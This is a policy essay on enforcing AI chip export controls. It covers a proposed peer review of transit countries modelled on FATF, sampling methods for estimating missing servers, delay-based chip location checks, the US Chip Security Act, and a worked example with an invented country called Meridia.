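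Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on chips alone. It copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that fail to meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chip-making states would likewise refuse to sell a country large quantities of the most advanced chips until a new international agency had found that the country regulated AI properly. Belfield thinks this would work because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agency. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to participate actively.

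Belfield admits that building such institutions may take decades. The IAEA agreed on its model rules for inspections about 13 years after its founding. At that pace, an agency founded in 2027 would have its rules around 2040.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a regime that could halt the training of any AI model above a set amount of compute. They separate setting the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, partly following money-laundering controls, and point out that inspectors cannot identify a violation without a clear rule. Some of their measures depend on chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A peer review that started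 soon would therefore have to rely on records, visits and simpler location checks.

The closest thing to an existing club is Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Its founding declaration sets out shared aims but no procedure for members to review one another. Singapore signed the declaration, but the United States still named Singapore as a diversion risk 11 months later.

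### The standard and the assessors

A transit country is unlikely to accept a standard that requires it to regard China as a threat. It might accept a narrower one that requires every controlled chip in the country to be in a place and with a user that its licence allows. Assessors would grade the country's laws separately from their results, as in a FATF evaluation.

| Subject | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
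|---|---|---|
| Exports and transit | Permits cover re-exports and goods passing through free trade zones | Shipments that officers open, and chips they seize |
| Chips in the country | Owners must report serial numbers and transfers | Share of delivered chips that assessors can find |
| Rented compute | Data centres must identify customers and those customers' owners | Response when an assessor poses as a customer |
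| Penalties | The maximum fine exceeds the profit on a shipment | Investigations, convictions and confiscated money |
| Cooperation | Agencies may share records with foreign investigators | Time taken to answer a request |

The share of chips that assessors can find should probably count most, because it is harder to inflate than seizures or prosecutions.

Assessors don't need to see every server to estimate this share. If a share m of the servers is missing and they pick n at random, then:

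chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − m)^n

If 1% of the servers are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing server. If assessors find all 300, they can be fairly confident that less than 1% are missing.

Reviewers have to draw their sample from the sellers' records, not from a list of data centres that the government provides. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that IAEA inspectors concentrated on individual facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency then began to assess each state as a whole.

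Sellers' records are incomplete too. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. Belfield proposes starting a registry with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. That would cover the largest buyers, but diverted chips often pass through small resellers. He would also have each owner record its sales, and hold the last recorded owner responsible if a chip went missing.

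The choice of assessors matters because some governments would gain from another country's bad grade. An Indonesian official, for example, might be glad to see data-centre investors leave Malaysia. A team could include officials from supplier states, officials from transit countries that do not compete with the country under review, and engineers from a permanent secretariat. The country under review should be able to respond to the findings but not veto them.

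The United States, as the strongest supplier, would also have to submit to review. Assessors could check how well American resellers vet their customers, whether Chinese companies rent restricted chips in Virginia, and whether H200s licensed for China stay with the licensed buyers. The United States already accepts reviews by FATF and by the OECD's bribery group, so the principle would not be new. If it refused, the review would add little to the American list beyond administrative work.

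### Checking where the chips are

Many governments will dislike having foreign inspectors in their data centres. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War, until the two sides agreed to rely on satellites and other means that needed no cooperation. Satellites would be much less useful for checking compute controls. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The American limit on rented compute is about 760 H100s, which draw only a tenth as much power.

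As a compromise, the country's own inspectors could visit the servers while foreign assessors choose which servers to inspect and watch by video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having staff carry a camera and follow unpredictable instructions, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. They rate this as less effective than an in-person visit.

Another approach is to give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a chip with a particular serial number to a nearby American embassy, which is too little time to bring it back from China unnoticed. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already remove chips that fail. In one group of 1,056 chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. In a peer review, a laboratory run by the secretariat would be a better destination than an embassy. Its staff would have to check for swapped serial numbers, because a smuggler could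 send a different chip with a false label.

A cheaper method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The time taken limits how far away it can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within four milliseconds of sending it a message, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is a reason to investigate but not evidence of smuggling, because the network may be busy or the message may have taken a long route.

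Location verification is inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that send the challenges. At $30,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy about 420 chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 of these servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

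The location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, since parts of Johor are only a few miles from Singapore. The check cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because chips have to be running and connected to reply.

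A determined smuggler can also try to defeat a delay-based location check by using an unusually fast connection to make a distant chip seem nearer, or by taking control of one of the servers that measure the delay. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of by a key, which worked up to 100% of the time in small tests. Even a location check that can be defeated helps if defeating it makes smuggling more expensive.

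On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location. Some location data could therefore reach auditors through a sales contract, without a treaty. However, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or roughly half a percent of the number Epoch AI counted worldwide. Voltgrid News reports that only Nvidia's two newest chip generations support the signed replies the software relies on. Researchers have tested a basic version of the method on the older H100, so extending it to older chips may be possible.

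Location checks do not show who is renting a chip, so assessors would also need the data centre's customer and billing records, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers already usable. It also reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested the software on customers trying to disguise their work. Even software that always recognised AI training could not determine who qualifies for the American exemption for recommendation systems, because companies train those too.

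### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of this evidence compulsory. Members of the US Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. It is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it. Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December.

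The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements and checks on chips' reply times. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits or inventories would satisfy the requirement. If a data centre knows the date of an audit, it can borrow servers to show the auditor. The department could therefore require anything from a continuous check on each chip's location to an annual form.

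The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement in November makes his account easier to believe.

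Nvidia has also objected to features that would let someone disable a chip remotely, saying they would give hackers a way in. The bill does not require such features. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that rules out requiring any mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch".

The main question for a peer review is who would see the data. If only American officials see it, Malaysia cannot use it to find smugglers or to check an accusation against itself. Supplier states could give each government the records for chips on its own territory and give assessors the records for the country under review. Malaysia asked for something similar on 1 December, when it requested the names of its chip importers.

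### A review of one country

Meridia is an invented transit country with a busy port and a growing data-centre industry. According to the sellers' records, it received 240,000 controlled chips in 30,000 servers between 2025 and 2027. Its review might go as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | Sellers give the assessors their delivery records |
| March 2028 | Assessors pick 400 servers at random and give 48 hours' notice |
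| June 2028 | Members publish the grades and agree a plan with Meridia |
| September 2028 | Deadline for the two quickest reforms passes |
| October 2028 | Members list Meridia, and suppliers halve new deliveries |
| June 2029 | Every data centre has reported its serial numbers and customers |
| September 2029 | Assessors check a new random sample of 300 servers |
| October 2029 | Members remove Meridia from the list |

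In March 2028 the assessors find 352 of the 400 servers in working order. Meridia has papers showing that owners scrapped or lawfully re-exported another 12. The remaining 36, or 9% of the sample, are missing. Across the whole country that would be about 21,600 chips, with a sampling error range of roughly 15,000 to 28,000.

Meridia's customs officers seized 480 chips over the same three years, about 2% of those that smugglers moved or tried to move. Its permit law does not cover goods in transit, and the maximum fine is $100,000, less than half the price of one server. No case has gone to court. Assessors posing as customers approached 20 data centres, and 14 offered to rent them chips without asking who owned their company.

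The published report would give totals and grades, and a confidential annex would name the companies and routes. Data-centre operators may still worry about trade secrets, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Assessors could limit that risk by checking serial numbers and customer records without examining what customers compute.

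Under the plan, Meridia has until September to extend its permit requirement to shipments in transit and raise the fine. By the following June it must complete a full inventory, make data centres identify their customers, and investigate every large group of missing servers. The plan sets no target for prosecutions because a government could meet one with small cases.

Meridia misses the September deadline. Its existing data centres keep their chips and technical support, much as airlines from a downgraded country keep their existing flights. New chips go only to sites that have passed an inspection, and the country's total allowance of new chips falls from 120,000 a year to 60,000. An honest company can still expand, but it has to compete for a smaller supply, which gives it a reason to press the government for reform.

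In September 2029, one of the 300 servers in the second sample is missing. The assessors can be 95% confident that less than 1.6% of the servers in the new inventory are missing, within the plan's limit of 2%. The improvement from 9% is too large to be luck. The inventory has not brought back the 21,600 chips, but prosecutors now know from it which companies had them last. After Meridia leaves the list, assessors check 100 servers each year without warning, to give it a reason to keep up its efforts.

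Whether Meridia would cooperate depends on what each choice costs it. Suppose reform costs $50 million a year and ends the smuggling of 7,200 chips a year, on which local traders earn $4,500 per chip, or about $32 million. Reform then costs the country about $82 million a year in total. If each chip withheld for a year costs the country $2,000 in wages, taxes and profits, a year on the list costs it $120 million, so reform is the better choice.

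If Meridia can replace half of the withheld chips with equally useful Chinese ones, a year on the list costs it only $60 million, and it would rather stay on the list than reform. If supplier states pay $30 million a year towards the inspections, reform costs Meridia $52 million and becomes worthwhile again. They should pay only once assessors have found the chips.

Chinese competition is probably a weaker threat now than these figures imply. Chinese companies still pay smugglers a premium for Nvidia's chips, so Chinese manufacturers are unlikely to have many comparable chips to spare for export. The threat will grow if those manufacturers produce more, and a review that takes ten years to set up may start when its main penalty is no longer effective.

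Listing Meridia alone could also shift smuggling to neighboring countries. FATF evaluates countries in turn over several years, but a chip review could cover all the main transit countries at once, because there are far fewer to evaluate.

### How compute differs from banking

The example borrows most of its steps from FATF, but the conditions are different.

| | FATF | A review of compute controls |
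|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Nearly every government says it wants to stop money laundering | Supplier states want the controls, while many transit countries profit from Chinese customers |
| Who applies the penalty | Many banks, each deciding for itself | A few chip sellers, under their governments' orders |
| What assessors can measure | Cases and confiscations, but not the total laundered | Chips delivered and chips found, but not easily who uses them |
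| Speed | Three to more than four years from evaluation to removal in Malta, the Emirates and South Africa | A chip may lose half its value in two years |
| Alternatives for a listed country | Few substitutes for banking in dollars and euros | Chinese chips, probably scarce for now |
| China's position | Member of FATF | Target of the controls, and opposed to them |

It is clearly easier to measure how well compute controls work than how well money-laundering controls do. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder in Kenya, so nobody can say what share of it the police stop. By contrast, factories can number each chip they make, which lets assessors estimate how many are missing.

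Cutting off chip supplies is also a more certain penalty than a place on FATF's list. Economists still dispute whether banks react to the list, but a data centre would certainly suffer if Nvidia stopped supplying it. However, a chip seller that cuts off a country may lose billions in sales, while a bank loses little by dropping a small foreign client. Governments would therefore have to order sellers to stop supplying a country, and keep those orders in place when their own companies complained.

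FATF's pace would be far too slow. If chips lose half their value every two years, those missing at evaluation would lose between 64% and 78% of their value in the time Malta, the Emirates and South Africa took to go from evaluation to removal from FATF's grey list. Meridia's review takes 21 months, and suppliers limit its deliveries after nine months. FATF has never worked that quickly, but a chip review would cover a narrower subject and could start from sellers' records.

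The hardest problem is the lack of a shared interest. China sits in FATF and helps decide whom it lists, whereas a chip review would exist largely to keep chips from Chinese companies. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's reaction to the Chip Security Act and two related bills in July. Transit countries that joined a review could expect Chinese pressure to leave it. Belfield hopes that fear of unsafe AI will eventually give governments a common reason to take part, and the agreement he proposes would in principle let China buy chips if it met the standard. That would make joining easier for a transit country to defend, but it is not what the United States currently wants from its controls.

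### Other ways to apply pressure

Supplier states could use their leverage without any review. Licensing by one government is much faster than a review, and the US rule issued in November took effect three days after publication. But officials then have to judge individual buyers, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few staff and old technology. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully meet its needs.

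Licensing also delays honest buyers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. His customers there have passed background checks, and he fears "vilifying an entire region". He would gladly install Nvidia's tracking software if that helped his customers get approval. Companies may therefore accept inspection sooner than their governments do, and supplier states could offer faster licences to any data centre that agrees to inspection.

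Supplier states could also make sellers pay for missing chips. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. They are not allowed to avoid finding out deliberately, but such avoidance is difficult to prove. Suppose a seller owed $30,000 for every chip that disappeared. In a country like Meridia, where 9% go missing, it would expect to pay $2,700 for each chip sold. If better checks cut the losses to 1%, it would expect to pay $300, so the checks would save it money if they cost less than $2,400 a chip.

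Seller liability would work without a transit government's consent, and it would put the burden on companies that can afford it and cannot easily disappear. Sellers might respond by refusing to serve small customers and risky countries, as some banks do. Liability would do little about a data centre that keeps its chips and rents them to a forbidden customer, unless it covered rentals too.

Whistleblowers could supply evidence under any of these systems. An employee who sees servers leave a warehouse can report it the same day, while a review team may not arrive for a year. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

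Controls on chipmaking machines need the cooperation of the fewest governments. The MATCH Act, which Congress plans to pass with the Chip Security Act, would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese machines in China and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their own rules. If this limited China's production of advanced chips, a country that lost access to Nvidia chips would have fewer alternatives, so the threat of listing it would stay credible for longer, though the act would not help locate missing servers in Malaysia.
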